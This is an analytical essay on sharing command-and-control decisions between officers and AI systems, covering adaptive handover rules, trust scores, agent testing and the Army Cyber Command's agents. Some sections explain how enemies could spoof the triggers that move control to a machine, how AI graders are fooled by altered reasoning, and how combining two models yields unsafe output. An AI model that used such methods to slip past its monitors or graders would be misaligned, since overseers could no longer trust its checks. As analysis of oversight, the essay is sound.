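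The proposal's main strength is its timing, because a person who shapes the search can influence options that someone who only reviews the results would never see. But a commander's intent is meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits, and software needs that intent in definite terms. "Keep the port open" has to become a number of ships, a period and a list of prohibitions. Once somebody has translated it, the commander may feel that no more thinking is needed.

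That would be a mistake by the proposal's own reasoning. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, which sets out the same model, attributes growing risk to weakening human engagement, not just to greater autonomy, so Annett and Giordano want governance to continue throughout an operation. Just as a firing rule needs an expiry date, early intent therefore needs someone responsible for revising it.

### Defending a port

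Suppose a commander must protect a port for 72 hours while a convoy unloads supplies. The enemy may attack with missiles or mine the harbour entrance. The software has four plans, whose figures are invented for this example.

| Plan | Loads landed if missiles | Loads landed if mines | Chance of serious civilian harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike launch sites in enemy territory | 95 | 45 | 15% |
| Ring the docks with interceptors | 90 | 40 | 10% |
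| Intercept missiles out at sea | 80 | 50 | 2% |
| Unload at three small harbours | 70 | 65 | 1% |

The software ranks plans by the average number of loads landed and displays the best three. An intelligence program has supplied a 10% chance of mines. The strike plan lands 95 loads without mines and 45 with them, so it scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90. The commander changes the inputs one at a time and keeps each change.

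| Human input | Resulting list |
|---|---|
| None: land as many loads as possible | Strike 90, docks 85, sea 77 |
| Unacceptable: attacking enemy territory, or more than a 5% chance of serious civilian harm | Sea 77, small harbours 69.5 |
| Assumption: the chance of mines is 50% | Small harbours 67.5, sea 65 |
| Aim: land at least 60 loads, however the enemy attacks | Small harbours only |

The plan that survives every change was not on the original list. A commander limited to that list would have chosen among three plans that all fail to land 60 loads if there are mines.

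The ranking of plans also depends on whether the commander states an unacceptable outcome as a limit or as a penalty. Suppose the software only subtracts half a load for each percentage point of civilian risk. At the original 10% chance of mines, the dock plan still ranks higher, scoring 80 to the sea plan's 76. Enough cargo can therefore offset a risk that the commander meant to rule out, which a limit would prevent.

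The choice of plan depends on the assumption about the enemy. If m is the chance of mines, the sea plan scores 80 − 30m and the small harbours score 70 − 5m, so they are equal when m is 40%. The staff does not need an exact estimate, but it does need to know whether the chance is probably above or below 40%.

Finally, the commander must specify when to stop. If 60 loads are enough and unloading is steady, the sea plan under missile attack reaches that number after 54 hours and the small harbours after about 62. The ships could then leave early, but software set to land as much as possible would keep them there for all 72 hours. The commander may also want the defenders to hold fire during a lull, and Annett and Giordano think human commanders are valuable partly because they can adjust the pace in this way.

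*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes future staffs in which planners give many such inputs in conversation. They would state objectives, forbid certain actions, change the weight of competing aims, or highlight part of a plan and tell the machine to fix it. The paper, mostly by US Army researchers, reports no trial of such a staff. The range of inputs is useful, but they have different effects. Asking the machine to fix part of the strike plan would improve that plan, while changing the aim would add the small harbours to the list.

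Picking the highest-scoring plan from the list also leaves a commander less able to adjust when the plan fails. If a mine explodes on the second day, that commander may know only that the score was wrong, while one who set the assumptions knows which one failed and what to change. The extra inputs take time, and Clark and colleagues concede that rerunning their software would use up some of its speed advantage, but this seems worthwhile when the convoy is still hours away.

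### Whether the commander's foresight is only nominal

The port example assumes that the commander has some basis for changing 10% to 50%. If the reports, the map and the warning about mines all come from software, the commander may only be passing one machine's conclusion to another. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who holds that a system has power over people when it controls what they see without disclosing what it left out. Johnson asks how much more human agency there is in a decision based on such information than in one a machine makes alone.

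In a fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine, a planning program fills a commander's screen with draft strike orders she did not request, while an officer assures her that another system was almost always right in training. The Mosaic games offer some support for this scene, since players could change the options in several ways but still accepted most of them.

This objection is strong against human estimates of the enemy but weaker against human decisions about aims and unacceptable outcomes, because a commander does not need a sensor to rule out strikes on enemy territory. Machines could still influence those decisions by making one aim look easy and another hopeless. Human staffs have always filtered information too, but a commander can question a staff officer about what a summary omitted.

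The most direct response is to use independent sources. Suppose a harbour pilot reports strange boats at night, and such a report is four times as likely if the enemy is laying mines as if it is not. The report raises a 10% chance of mines to about 31%, which is still too low to make the small harbours the better plan. A second, independent report of the same strength raises the chance to 64%, and the small harbours become the better plan. But if both reports trace back to the same pilot, the chance stays at 31%. Tracing each report to its origin takes people and time, and jamming may cut off the best alternative source.

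Drafting a plan before seeing the machine's protects against a different error, anchoring. It does not correct a false picture, because a commander whose map omits the mines will ignore them too. Clark and colleagues' worry about habitual tactics is also reasonable, but the commander can compare the draft with the machine's plans without having to use the draft. Their games did not test drafting and comparing together, because the Mosaic cells could not write their own plans and the traditional team had no machine plans to compare with its own.

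Writing down assumptions takes the least effort. For the port, the staff would record the 10% estimate, its source, who accepted it, and that the choice would change if the estimate reached 40%. Other people could then challenge the number without understanding the software. A written list covers only what somebody thought of, and this one would not help if saboteurs attacked the cranes. But it does let a reviewer check whether the commander is anticipating events, by asking what evidence would make the commander abandon the plan. If the commander can name only a lower score on the screen, they have left that part of anticipation to the machine.

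## Moving responsibility between human and machine during operations

The staff at the port recorded that it would choose a different plan if the chance of mines reached 40%. A designer can likewise write a rule for when a task should pass from an officer to a machine and when it should come back. Changing function allocation during an operation according to such a rule is called adaptive allocation. On the ship near the strait, an officer might identify every track on a quiet morning, while software might identify some of the tracks when thirty appear at once.

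The initial allocation depends on estimates of time, cost and error rates that can go out of date within minutes. Adaptive allocation is meant to adjust the division of responsibility as those estimates change. But each adjustment takes time and attention, so a badly written rule for when to make one can make the force slower than a fixed division would.

### What can trigger a change

Abbass describes critical events, measurements and predictive models as triggers for moving responsibility between human and machine. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser, 2009) lists physiological signs as another trigger and notes that designers can combine several triggers. The operator can also request the change. *What to Automate* (2013) calls automation that changes at the operator's request "adaptable", as with an autopilot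 that a pilot can adjust at any time.

| Trigger | What it detects | How late it is | How an enemy could provoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical event | Something planners named beforehand, such as a missile crossing a set range | Not late, if planners chose an early enough event | Fly drones that look like missiles |
| Measured performance | Missed tracks or slow replies to alerts | Performance has already dropped | Send many ambiguous tracks |
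| Physiological signs | Changes in heart rate, breathing or brain activity | Behind the load, because the body reacts to it | Frighten the crew or keep them awake |
| Predictive model | The load that the present situation should cause | Can be ahead of the overload | Add cheap tracks that the model counts as difficult |
| Operator's request | What officers notice about their own load | Often late, and an overloaded officer may never ask | Distract the officer, or make the machine look faulty |

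Planners can match critical events to current tactics, but they have to anticipate the events. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* (De Greef and Arciszewski, 2009) suggests using critical ranges, such as the distance by which a crew must have identified a track or engaged a missile. On the invented ship, an interceptor needs 5.6 s to meet a missile 5 km away, so the ship must fire by the time a 300 m/s missile is 6.7 km away, or a 900 m/s missile 10 km away. A rule could leave the decision with the officer until then and let the machine act only if the officer has not. This gives the officer as much time as possible, but it treats silence as consent, so the machine still needs carefully written firing conditions.

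A range doesn't show how busy the officer is, a weakness of critical events that de Greef and Arciszewski had pointed out in a 2007 paper. Measuring performance addresses this, but laboratory studies often do it by giving people an artificial extra task, which is impractical on a warship. The two researchers instead have the officer and the machine each build a picture of the tracks. If the pictures increasingly differ, and the officer takes longer to answer alerts about the differences, the officer is probably overloaded. But the pictures also differ when the machine is wrong. An enemy who deceived the machine's sensors could make the officer look overloaded, and the rule would then give more work to the deceived machine.

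Physiological signs are ambiguous in a different way, because a person who works harder to keep up may show signs of high load while still performing well. A rule that relied on heart rate alone would take the task away from someone who was handling it well.

A system with a predictive model of workload can act before performance drops. De Greef and Arciszewski use Neerincx's model, which estimates load from the share of time a person is occupied, the difficulty of the work and how often the person has to switch between tasks. A common guideline is that people should not be busy more than 70–80% of the time. To test the model, 18 students worked through naval scenarios with 9, 19 and 34 tracks, and the load they reported rose with the number of tracks. The scenarios with more tracks also contained more hostile ones, so the test cannot separate the effect of the number of tracks from the effect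 of their difficulty.

Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, go further and search for a strategy that keeps a system safe whatever the modelled person does. They reduce a detailed simulation of human thinking to a simpler model, then treat the automation and the person as players in a game. If the automation has no winning strategy, the designer refines the model or gives the automation more controls. The guarantee covers only behaviour that the model includes. Their example, a simplified driving task with a simulated driver, is very different from operations with a frightened crew.

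Because each trigger misses some situations, de Greef and Arciszewski combine measured performance with a predictive model and keep critical ranges as a backup. An enemy would then have to manipulate more than one measure, though a large swarm of drones might well affect all of them.

### Who may order the switch

If only the officer can order a switch, the machine cannot take over unexpectedly, but the officer has the least attention to spare for requesting help when they need it most. If the machine can switch by itself, help arrives sooner but may be unwanted.

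In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, Inagaki (1995) concluded that it is unwise to insist on human control in every case. His analysis accounted for people distrusting a computer's warning or misjudging the situation, and for the process continuing to change while they think. He later studied take-off decisions, where a pilot who takes too long to decide to stop may run out of runway.

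A simplified calculation shows why the answer depends on time. Suppose the ship's software warns that an attack has begun and that it should take over the interceptors. Let w be the chance that the warning is right, q the chance that the officer fails to approve a correct warning in time, and r the chance that the officer would reject a false one. If M is the loss from a missed handover and F the loss from a needless one, the machine should be allowed to switch by itself when

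wqM > (1 − w)rF.

If w is 0.8, r is 0.9, and M and F are both 100, the right side is 18 and the left side is 80q, so the machine should have authority when q, the officer's chance of failing, is above 22.5%. An officer with a minute to decide might fail 5% of the time and should keep authority, but with only 12 seconds the officer might fail 70% of the time, and the machine should have it. If a nearby air route raises F, the harm from a needless handover, to 1,000, the right side rises to 180. The left side cannot exceed 80, so no value of q justifies an automatic switch.

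False warnings make officers slower to believe the next warning, which raises q and seems to favour the machine. But they also mean w is low. If only 30% of warnings are right, the machine should not switch by itself even in the original case, however slow the officer is.

A commander can also let either the officer or the machine shift responsibility within limits set before the patrol. De Greef and Arciszewski's system has four levels. At the lowest, the machine gives advice when the officer looks for it. At the second, it also points out where its picture differs from the officer's. At the third, it acts but tells the officer, who can intervene. At the highest, it acts without telling the officer. The commander might let the machine identify tracks at any level but forbid it to raise its control of the interceptors to the highest. The officer could lower any level and could always stop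 a shot.

An officer can stop one shot in a second, but taking back the whole air defence in the middle of an attack may be the most dangerous transfer of control. The console should warn the officer when there is too little time to do it.

### A switching rule for the ship

At 15 s a track, the officer's load, as a share of the time available, is

load = arrivals per minute × 15/60.

Four tracks a minute would take up all of the officer's time. Under a single-threshold rule, the machine takes over identification when the load rises above 0.75, and the officer takes it back when the load falls below 0.75. Under a two-threshold rule, the machine takes over when the load reaches 0.8, and the officer takes it back only when the load has fallen to 0.5.

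| Minute | Arrivals | Load | In control, one threshold | In control, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.70 | Officer | Officer |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.80 | Machine | Machine |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.725 | Officer | Machine |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.775 | Machine | Machine |

With the single threshold, control changes three times in response to small variations in traffic, compared with once for the pair. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis, and thermostats use it to keep a heater from repeatedly turning on and off.

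The rule has to calculate load from arrivals rather than from how busy the officer is, because the officer's actual load falls close to zero once the machine takes over. A rule based on actual load would immediately return the task, overload the officer and remove the task again.

The gap's drawback is that the machine keeps the task at loads of 0.6 or 0.7, which the officer could manage. If the machine misjudges harmless tracks more often than the officer does, the gap will lead to more of those mistakes. An enemy could also exploit the gap. One burst of 3.2 tracks a minute would put the machine in control, and 2.1 a minute, or 126 cheap drones or false tracks an hour, would then keep it there. The officer therefore needs a way to take the task back early, and the rule should require an alert if the machine has been in control for, say, half an hour.

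### Regaining the picture

Software that has followed every track can take over a task almost immediately, but handing the task back to a person takes longer. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a paper on automation that reaches its limits, points out that the person taking over has to understand both the situation and how the machine was handling it. Gaining that understanding may take longer than doing the task without the machine would have.

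Suppose the officer needs 40 s to understand the situation again and 15 s to decide, or 55 s in all. A 300 m/s missile leaves a time budget of about 62 s, so the machine has to hand back the decision within the first 7 s. If the machine spends 10 s trying and failing to classify the track, the officer has 52 s left and will finish 3 s too late. A 900 m/s missile leaves only 11.5 s, so a return to human control is always too late. In such cases the machine needs a default that does little harm, such as launching decoys.

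More tracks arrive while the officer is catching up. If H is the time needed to regain the picture and ρ is the load, the officer has cleared the backlog after

H/(1 − ρ).

With H at 40 s, this is 80 s at a load of 0.5, 160 s at 0.75 and 400 s at 0.9. The shorter time is a good reason to return the task at a load of 0.5 rather than 0.75, though the formula assumes that tracks can wait, and some can't.

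Frequent switching can therefore make a force less agile, even though each switch responds to a change. In minute 3 of the single-threshold rule, the officer has the task for 60 s and spends 40 s regaining the picture, which leaves time to decide on one track while nearly three arrive. The machine could have dealt with them all, but the rule had just moved the task to the officer.

Frequent switching causes confusion and distraction as well as lost time. A crew whose equipment changes mode every minute has many chances to misunderstand who is doing what, as the Patriot tactical director did with the order to bring launchers to ready. Other ships may not know whether a person or a machine is answering them. An officer who spends the battle taking over and handing back control has little attention left to notice that the enemy has changed tactics.

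A designer can weigh the overhead of switching control against the benefit, and *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams* includes coordination overhead in its model for this reason. If machine control saves 2 units of loss a minute and the two handovers add 10, switching is worthwhile only if the high load lasts more than five minutes. The switching rule cannot determine in advance how long the high load will last, so someone has to forecast it.

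Better design can also shorten the handover. In de Greef and Arciszewski's design, the machine and the officer keep separate pictures, so an officer returning to the task can start with the tracks on which the pictures differ. Moving a few tracks at a time instead of the whole task should also help, because the officer never loses the picture completely.

### Experiments with people

In the main experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, 16 young adults each ran twelve five-minute simulated reconnaissance missions. They identified targets seen by an uncrewed aircraft, rerouted a ground vehicle, answered radio calls, and pressed a key when an icon moved on the map. In some missions they had no automated help. In others, software took over target identification halfway through, regardless of the participant's performance. In the adaptive missions, the software took over at the same point, but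 only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far.

| | No automation | Fixed automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |

The difference between fixed and adaptive automation was statistically significant for map changes and workload, but not for the questions. Participants noticed about 35% more map changes with adaptive automation. One passage of the paper gives 54%, but the paper's own averages do not support that figure.

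The evidence that automation helped looks strong, but it is hard to tell why adaptive automation did better than fixed. The rule withheld the software in only four of the 64 adaptive missions. In the other 60, participants received the same help at the same moment as in the fixed missions. Leaving out the participants who went without it gave similar results, so something other than the rule may have produced the difference. The software also stayed on once it had started, so the experiment could not measure any harm from returning a task to a person.

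De Greef and Arciszewski worked with more realistic subjects, four warfare officers and four assistants from the Dutch navy. In scenarios of about 20 minutes, they built a picture of the sea around a simulated ship and defended it. The smuggling scenarios contained more ambiguous tracks than the conventional warfare ones. In the smuggling scenarios, the officers left more tracks waiting and took longer to respond to alerts, but they did not report a higher workload. One said he should have given the highest workload rating much of the time, because he had not finished the work.

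The officers had apparently kept their workload comfortable by paying less attention to distant tracks. This is a sensible way to get through an eight-hour watch, but it undermines any rule that provides help only when the operator asks for it. Physiological signs could also fail to reveal the problem, because an officer who has dropped part of the job may be calm.

Those results came from runs without adaptive automation. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, published in 2010, reports results from eight naval officers who used it, probably in the same series of trials. Efficiency improved by 60% overall and by 65% in the more complicated scenarios, and the researchers found no harmful side effects. The gain is large, and it came from trained officers doing something close to their real job. But eight people are too few to rule out occasional harm. If adaptive automation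 seriously confused one officer in ten, about 43% of trials with eight officers would miss the problem. The comparison with non-adaptive equipment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from switching at the right moment and how much from having more automation.

Much of the newer work, including that of Hajnorouzi and colleagues, uses simulated people. These simulations take few resources and can find faults in a rule, but they cannot replace rerunning the Dutch trials with more officers, current AI and repeated returns to human control.

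### Trust as a reason to move a task

Both a busy officer and a machine that becomes less reliable during a mission are reasons to change the allocation. Abbass describes a form of adaptive allocation based on trust, which takes functions away from a machine that appears to have been hacked or spoofed. It also gives functions to the machine if there are signs that someone else has taken the operator's place. An enemy might exploit this by making an uncompromised machine look hacked during an attack, so that an unprepared officer has to take over.

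In *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) propose that each member of a team, human or machine, keep a trust score for every other member and adjust it during the mission. Trust has three parts: capability (whether a teammate can do the job now), predictability (how likely it is to succeed), and integrity (whether it keeps to the team's goals and to legal and ethical limits). If the most capable teammate has a low trust score, the task may go to the next most capable.

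A simulation applied the idea to four software agents in a maze. A red square was a token to collect for one agent but a trap for others, so an agent could not always predict its teammates' actions from its own observations. The combined trust score rose and fell during the runs, as expected. The simulation involved no people and did not compare the result with a fixed allocation, so it illustrates the idea but does not show that the idea improves performance.

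The agents' scores also show that a total can hide important differences. Two agents each had a total of 9 for how well they could perform the team's functions, but one was good at collecting tokens and poor at helping teammates, while the other was the reverse. A commander who knew only the totals could not have chosen between them, so trust should be scored separately for each task. Baber and colleagues also suggest that people and machines share accountability when a mission fails, but this confuses performing a task with being accountable for it.

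Trust can also fall too quickly. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated an officer and an AI system judging whether a planned cyberattack on a city's air defences would harm civilians excessively. The AI's authority U changed at the rate

0.45T + 0.35S − 0.25σ,

where T is the officer's trust, S is how far the two share a picture of the situation, and σ is uncertainty. At the start these were 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, so authority grew at a rate of 0.18. After about 30 simulated minutes trust collapsed, the AI lost its authority abruptly, and the expected military advantage fell sharply. On a real staff, an abrupt withdrawal would also give the officer a large amount of unfamiliar work all at once. A gradual reduction, one task at a time, would be easier to absorb if the AI was still safe enough to use.

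In this model the AI also loses authority when the officer's mental load passes a limit, which is the opposite of the ship's switching rule. Either rule can be right, because giving the machine more work relieves an overloaded officer if that work needs no checking, but adds to the load if the officer has to review everything the machine does. The model is unclear on this point. Maathuis and Cools describe automation as reducing load, but in their printed equation load grows faster as the AI's authority rises.

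### Army Cyber Command's agents

US Army Cyber Command, which runs, defends and attacks computer networks, is changing how it divides work between people and machines much more slowly, over days and weeks. According to MeriTalk (2026), the command began building AI agents in April under Task Force Lexington. The first agents did the work of a few specialists, such as data engineers. The command has since mapped out the agents for a whole Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends networks.

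For each task, the task force asks whether an agent may do it alone or a person should still check it. Ceder reports in Military Times that a governance board decides. Each agent has the same work role as a human, and people check and retrain the agents as needed.

On 12 October 2026, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that all of the agents' work still had a human in the loop. He did not specify whether a person approves every action before it takes effect or reviews some of the work at the daily check-in. The difference matters a great deal for an agent that attacks a network but hardly at all for one that sorts log files.

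Deciding task by task has clear advantages over trusting or distrusting an agent as a whole. The board can let the agent act without approval when errors are easy to reverse, as in isolating a suspicious laptop, and still require approval for deleting data. The board has time to review evidence, and its decisions don't force anyone to take over during an emergency. It can also change the rules, which makes the command more adaptive, whereas the ship's switching rule only carries out a policy that somebody has already written.

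If the command retrains an agent after it has done 300 tasks correctly, however, that record describes the earlier version. The board should treat a retrained agent as partly new and check it more closely for a while.

Human checks will be harder to maintain as agents get faster. Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, although he gave no figures on quality. Six months is about 125 working days. If checking the work takes a tenth as long as the officer took to do it, the check takes 12 or 13 days and accounts for most of the delay. The command will then be tempted to release the task because checking is slow, whether or not the agent has proved reliable.

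Project Griffin, a separate Army programme, is meant to let software act against intruders. The planned system would serve as the central decision-making component in the automated defence of the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. It would respond within parameters set by a human operator, or together with the operator. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said he expected to announce awards on 16 October to two companies chosen from more than 100 submissions.

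When software is pre-authorised to disconnect any server showing certain signs of attack, an intruder who knows those signs could fake them on the server that a headquarters needs most. Reconnecting it might take minutes, but if the software disconnected it again each time, the headquarters could lose it for the whole battle. A limit on repeated disconnections would let a person step in, but it could also leave a server online that an enemy really had taken over.

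## Testing whether the division works

Before an army relies on Project Griffin's software, or a navy on the ship's switching rule, it needs to know under what conditions the arrangement works. A successful exercise shows that it worked once, in conditions the organisers chose. A better measure would cover many conditions, including some the force has never faced.

### Counting the circumstances a force can handle

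Alberts, in *Agility Quotient (AQ)*, describes such a measure in three steps. Analysts list the missions and circumstances that a force might face, which he calls the Endeavor Space. They project whether the force could operate successfully in each part of that space, and then add up the results. *C2 Agility* (2017), a set of slides, defines agility as the area of the space in which the force can succeed. If analysts divide the space into equal cells, this becomes

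agility = cells with acceptable performance / all cells.

Suppose the force near the strait has put some launchers on uncrewed vessels, so an officer's approval has to reach them by radio. An attack may be slow or fast, and familiar or new. Communications may be full, degraded or absent. The table shows whose decision would keep performance acceptable in each of the 12 combinations in this invented example.

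| Attack | Full communications | Degraded | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, familiar | Officer or machine | Officer or machine | Machine |
| Slow, new | Officer | Officer | Neither |
| Fast, familiar | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Fast, new | Neither | Neither | Neither |

If an officer must approve every reaction, the force succeeds in the four slow cells that have some communications and scores 33%. Fixed machine rules carried on board the vessels succeed in the six familiar cells and score 50%. A perfect switching rule, which always gave the decision to the officer or the machine rules, whichever could handle it, would succeed in eight cells and score 67%.

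The four uncovered cells contain all attacks that are both fast and new, and slow, new attacks when the force has no communications. Moving the decision between officer and machine cannot help in these cases, so the force would need earlier warning, a second radio path or new rules.

Perfect switching is an upper limit. In six of the 12 cells, success depends on choosing the right decision-maker, while in two either would do. If the switching rule chooses wrongly in a share e of those six, it covers on average

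2 + 6(1 − e) cells.

If it is wrong more than a third of the time, this falls below six, and the force would do better with fixed machine rules. In Alberts's account, a force's agility similarly depends on how many C2 approaches it has, how agile each one is, and how well the force can switch between them.

### How weighting changes the ranking

The plain count treats all cells as equally likely. Suppose that on a quiet patrol 80% of attacks are slow and some communications are available 95% of the time. In a war these figures might fall to 30% and 70%. Suppose also that 60% of attacks are familiar in both cases and that the three conditions are independent.

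| Weighting | Officer approves everything | Fixed machine rules | Perfect switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cells equal | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Quiet patrol | 76% | 60% | 90% |
| War | 21% | 60% | 68% |

The officer does better than the fixed rules on the quiet patrol and much worse in the war, although neither has changed.

Weighting by harm can also reverse the order. Suppose again that all cells are equally likely, and give a failure in a familiar cell a harm of 1 and a failure in a new cell a harm of c. Human approval fails in four familiar and four new cells, for a total harm of 4 + 4c. The fixed rules fail in six new cells, for a total of 6c, so the officer is the better choice if c is above 2. This weighting still treats failures in the same cell as equally harmful under both arrangements, although a machine that fails may shoot down an airliner, while an approval that never arrives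 prevents the launcher from firing. Testers should record what happened in each failure as well as how many there were.

The scores also depend on how analysts draw the cells. If they split "familiar" into three known types of missile, the grid grows to 24 cells. The fixed rules then cover 18 of them, while human approval still covers a third. The machine's score rises from 50% to 75% although the machine hasn't improved. A supplier could raise its product's score this way, perhaps without meaning to, so people with no stake in the result should draw the grid before testing begins.

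A grid of successes and failures also leaves out how long a failure lasts. Alberts judges the value of agility partly by how long a force stays outside the acceptable range and how far outside it falls. Suppose stopping 90% of missiles is acceptable, but the fixed rules stop only 60% after the enemy changes tactics. If the force takes ten days to approve new rules, the shortfall is 30 × 10 = 300 percentage-point days. If the crew may adjust a threshold themselves and recover in two days, the shortfall is 60. Designers can use this calculation to put a rough value on adaptiveness.

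Alberts is cautious about all scenario-based scores. Some analysts choose the most likely situations and others the most stressful, but he expects preconceptions and groupthink to narrow either set. He also warns against treating past successes as proof of adequate agility, because they cover few of the possible stresses.

His alternative is an "agility quotient", modelled on intelligence tests, which would score a force on qualities such as flexibility without running it through scenarios. But he says researchers still need experiments to validate the indicators, so designers cannot yet use such a score in place of trials. Some of his questions are already useful, including whether anyone monitors which approach to C2 the force is actually using. This matters if, for example, an officer approves everything, because a trial meant to test human approval would then be testing the machine.

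### Stressing the system on purpose

Simpson and colleagues propose a "chaos team" inside the C2 organisation to find failures that an ordinary exercise would miss. The team would test AI models on extreme or very unlikely situations and look for wrong predictions. Developers would then work out why the model failed and what it should have done, and retrain it to handle a wider range of similar cases. A program could also generate scenarios and receive a reward each time one defeats the C2 system.

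Simpson and colleagues add two methods from computing. In computational red teaming, software designs challenges for itself and its surroundings and develops new tactics in response. In chaos engineering, people deliberately break parts of a working network to see whether the rest keeps running. On the ship, testers might cut a data link during an exercise, or flood it as a cyberattack would, and watch what happens to the tracks and orders. Simpson and colleagues want the tests to stress crews as well as machines, and they concede that armed forces would need a large change of culture to learn from failures they inflict on themselves.

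Strong stress can reveal damage that doesn't show at all under mild stress. For example, the ship with 32 interceptors fires two at each cheap drone under its rule. Suppose four real missiles follow the drones, each missile needs two interceptors, and every pair hits.

| Drones | Interceptors left | Missiles that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 0 |
| 14 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 0 | 4 |

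With 16 drones, every missile gets through, although the ship would appear safe in tests with eight and 12. Taleb calls this kind of accelerating harm fragility.

Simpson and colleagues want such tests to lead to overcompensation. After a test with 16 drones, the force might write and practise a rule for handling 24, perhaps by reserving eight interceptors for the real missiles and leaving the drones to guns. A later raid by 24 drones could then do less harm than 16 would have done before.

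### Whether the result is antifragile

A force that improves in this way has gained from a shock, but only one that somebody had imagined. Practising against 24 drones does not prepare it for an enemy that fakes a friendly ship's announcement to get a missile through. For the antifragility claim to hold, stress of one kind should also make the force better at handling kinds that nobody rehearsed.

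Testers could check whether training carries over to new problems by keeping some scenarios out of it. Suppose two teams each write 50 scenarios, and the force passes 20 in each set. It then trains on one team's set and passes 45 of those. If it now passes 22 of the other team's, it has mostly learned to handle the problems it was shown. If it passes 35, it has probably learned something more general.

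Even then, both teams may share blind spots. Simpson and colleagues themselves argue that artificial training data carries the assumptions of the military culture that produces it, including its beliefs about how an enemy will fight. Some of the withheld scenarios should therefore come from outside, such as an ally whose officers trained under different doctrine.

Retraining on extreme cases can also make a machine worse at ordinary ones. Suppose that heavy training on mass attacks cuts the invented machine's misses from 5% to 1% but raises its wrong engagements from 2% to 4%. Its expected loss, previously 6 − p for a chance p that the track is hostile, is now

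0.01 × 100p + 0.04 × 300(1 − p) = 12 − 11p.

This is an improvement only when p exceeds 60%. A navy that measured only success against mass attacks would install the new version everywhere, including near air routes, where it would do about twice as much harm as the old one.

Simpson and colleagues' paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it cannot show that a C2 system becomes antifragile through such a programme. The case for using deliberate stress to prepare for shocks people can imagine is much stronger, because each test can reveal a particular fault that somebody can fix. Simpson and colleagues also note that a force can learn from real shocks only if it survives them. When a ship is lost with its crew, only the rest of the navy can learn from the loss.

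### What tests of AI agents can support

The Department of War promised rigorous testing when it announced Agent Network. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), Richard, Frase and colleagues ask how much confidence such tests could justify. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO organisations, and interviewed about a dozen specialists.

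Richard and colleagues use the idea of an assurance case, which consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting them. For example, the claim might be that an agent will not recommend firing at airliners, and the evidence might be its behaviour in 500 simulated flights. The argument then has to explain why the agent's behaviour in those simulations is a guide to its behaviour with real flights. They think testing of agents fails at this step, because established methods rely on eight assumptions that hold less well for agents. They derive ten narrower claims that testers might still be able to support.

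| Group | What established tests assume | Narrower claims to test instead |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the system | Testers can sort its behaviour into classes; they know its inputs; its set of tools and connections is fixed | The agent is fit for one limited role; testers can spot a bad plan behind an acceptable answer; software checks dangerous actions against rules before they happen |
| Stability | Repeated trials sample one stable process; evidence lasts until a declared change; the objective stays fixed | Testers can tell real change from random variation; they can find its cause and judge whether it was justified; corrections reach everything they should in time |
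| Combining parts | A part behaves inside the whole much as it did alone | Testers can measure how the whole departs from its parts; they can observe messages between agents; they can trace errors; they can detect new behaviour |
| Supervision | A person can understand the system and intervene in time | None assessed |

Sorting behaviour into classes fails in one of the study's scenarios, where an agent reassigns units. The agent might move a maintenance unit between two support areas, or remove the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are unit reassignments, so a tester who sampled one example of each class could approve the agent after seeing only the harmless move.

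Separate tests of each part are poor evidence of how the parts will work together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which each of two AI models complied with fewer than 3% of harmful requests, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe output 43% of the time. The attacker chose that combination to do harm, so the 43% figure doesn't predict how often a military system would fail.

A long task also needs testing from beginning to end. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and errors are independent, it completes a 30-step plan without error about 55% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because each step's output feeds the next. Testers therefore have to run the whole task many times from the same starting point. Eight successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%, and 80 successes in 100 runs with a rate from about 71%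 to 87%.

Using another AI model to grade the runs would save labour, but Richard and colleagues advise against certifying a system on such grades. They cite work in which changing an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Checking actions before they happen looks more dependable where people can state the rule exactly. For example, software can block a tool from issuing a firing order that lacks an officer's authorisation, but it cannot check in the same way whether a plan serves the commander's intent.

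The study infers most of the strain on the eight assumptions from how agents and test methods work, rather than from tests. Secret programmes may have solved some of the problems it lists, and several of the methods it suggests are new and untried in C2. Its diagnosis still seems sound, because anyone can check the main steps against an agent's design.

### An agent that remembers

In one scenario, an agent maintains the picture of the sea around a group of ships. It chooses which radars, aircraft and submarines to get more data from, and it keeps its memory when one watch of officers relieves another. The new watch inherits the agent's observations and past conclusions, and the agent does not mark which is which.

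Suppose testers approve this agent on a Monday, with its memory empty. On Tuesday a boat near the strait switches off its identification signal. The agent concludes that the boat is smuggling goods and poses no military threat, and stores this in memory. On Wednesday the next watch sees the boat labeled "harmless" on the screen, with no sign that the label is a guess. By the following Monday the agent has stopped requesting aircraft to check the boat, which has begun laying mines. A copy of the agent with an empty memory, given the same radar data, would have requested another check.

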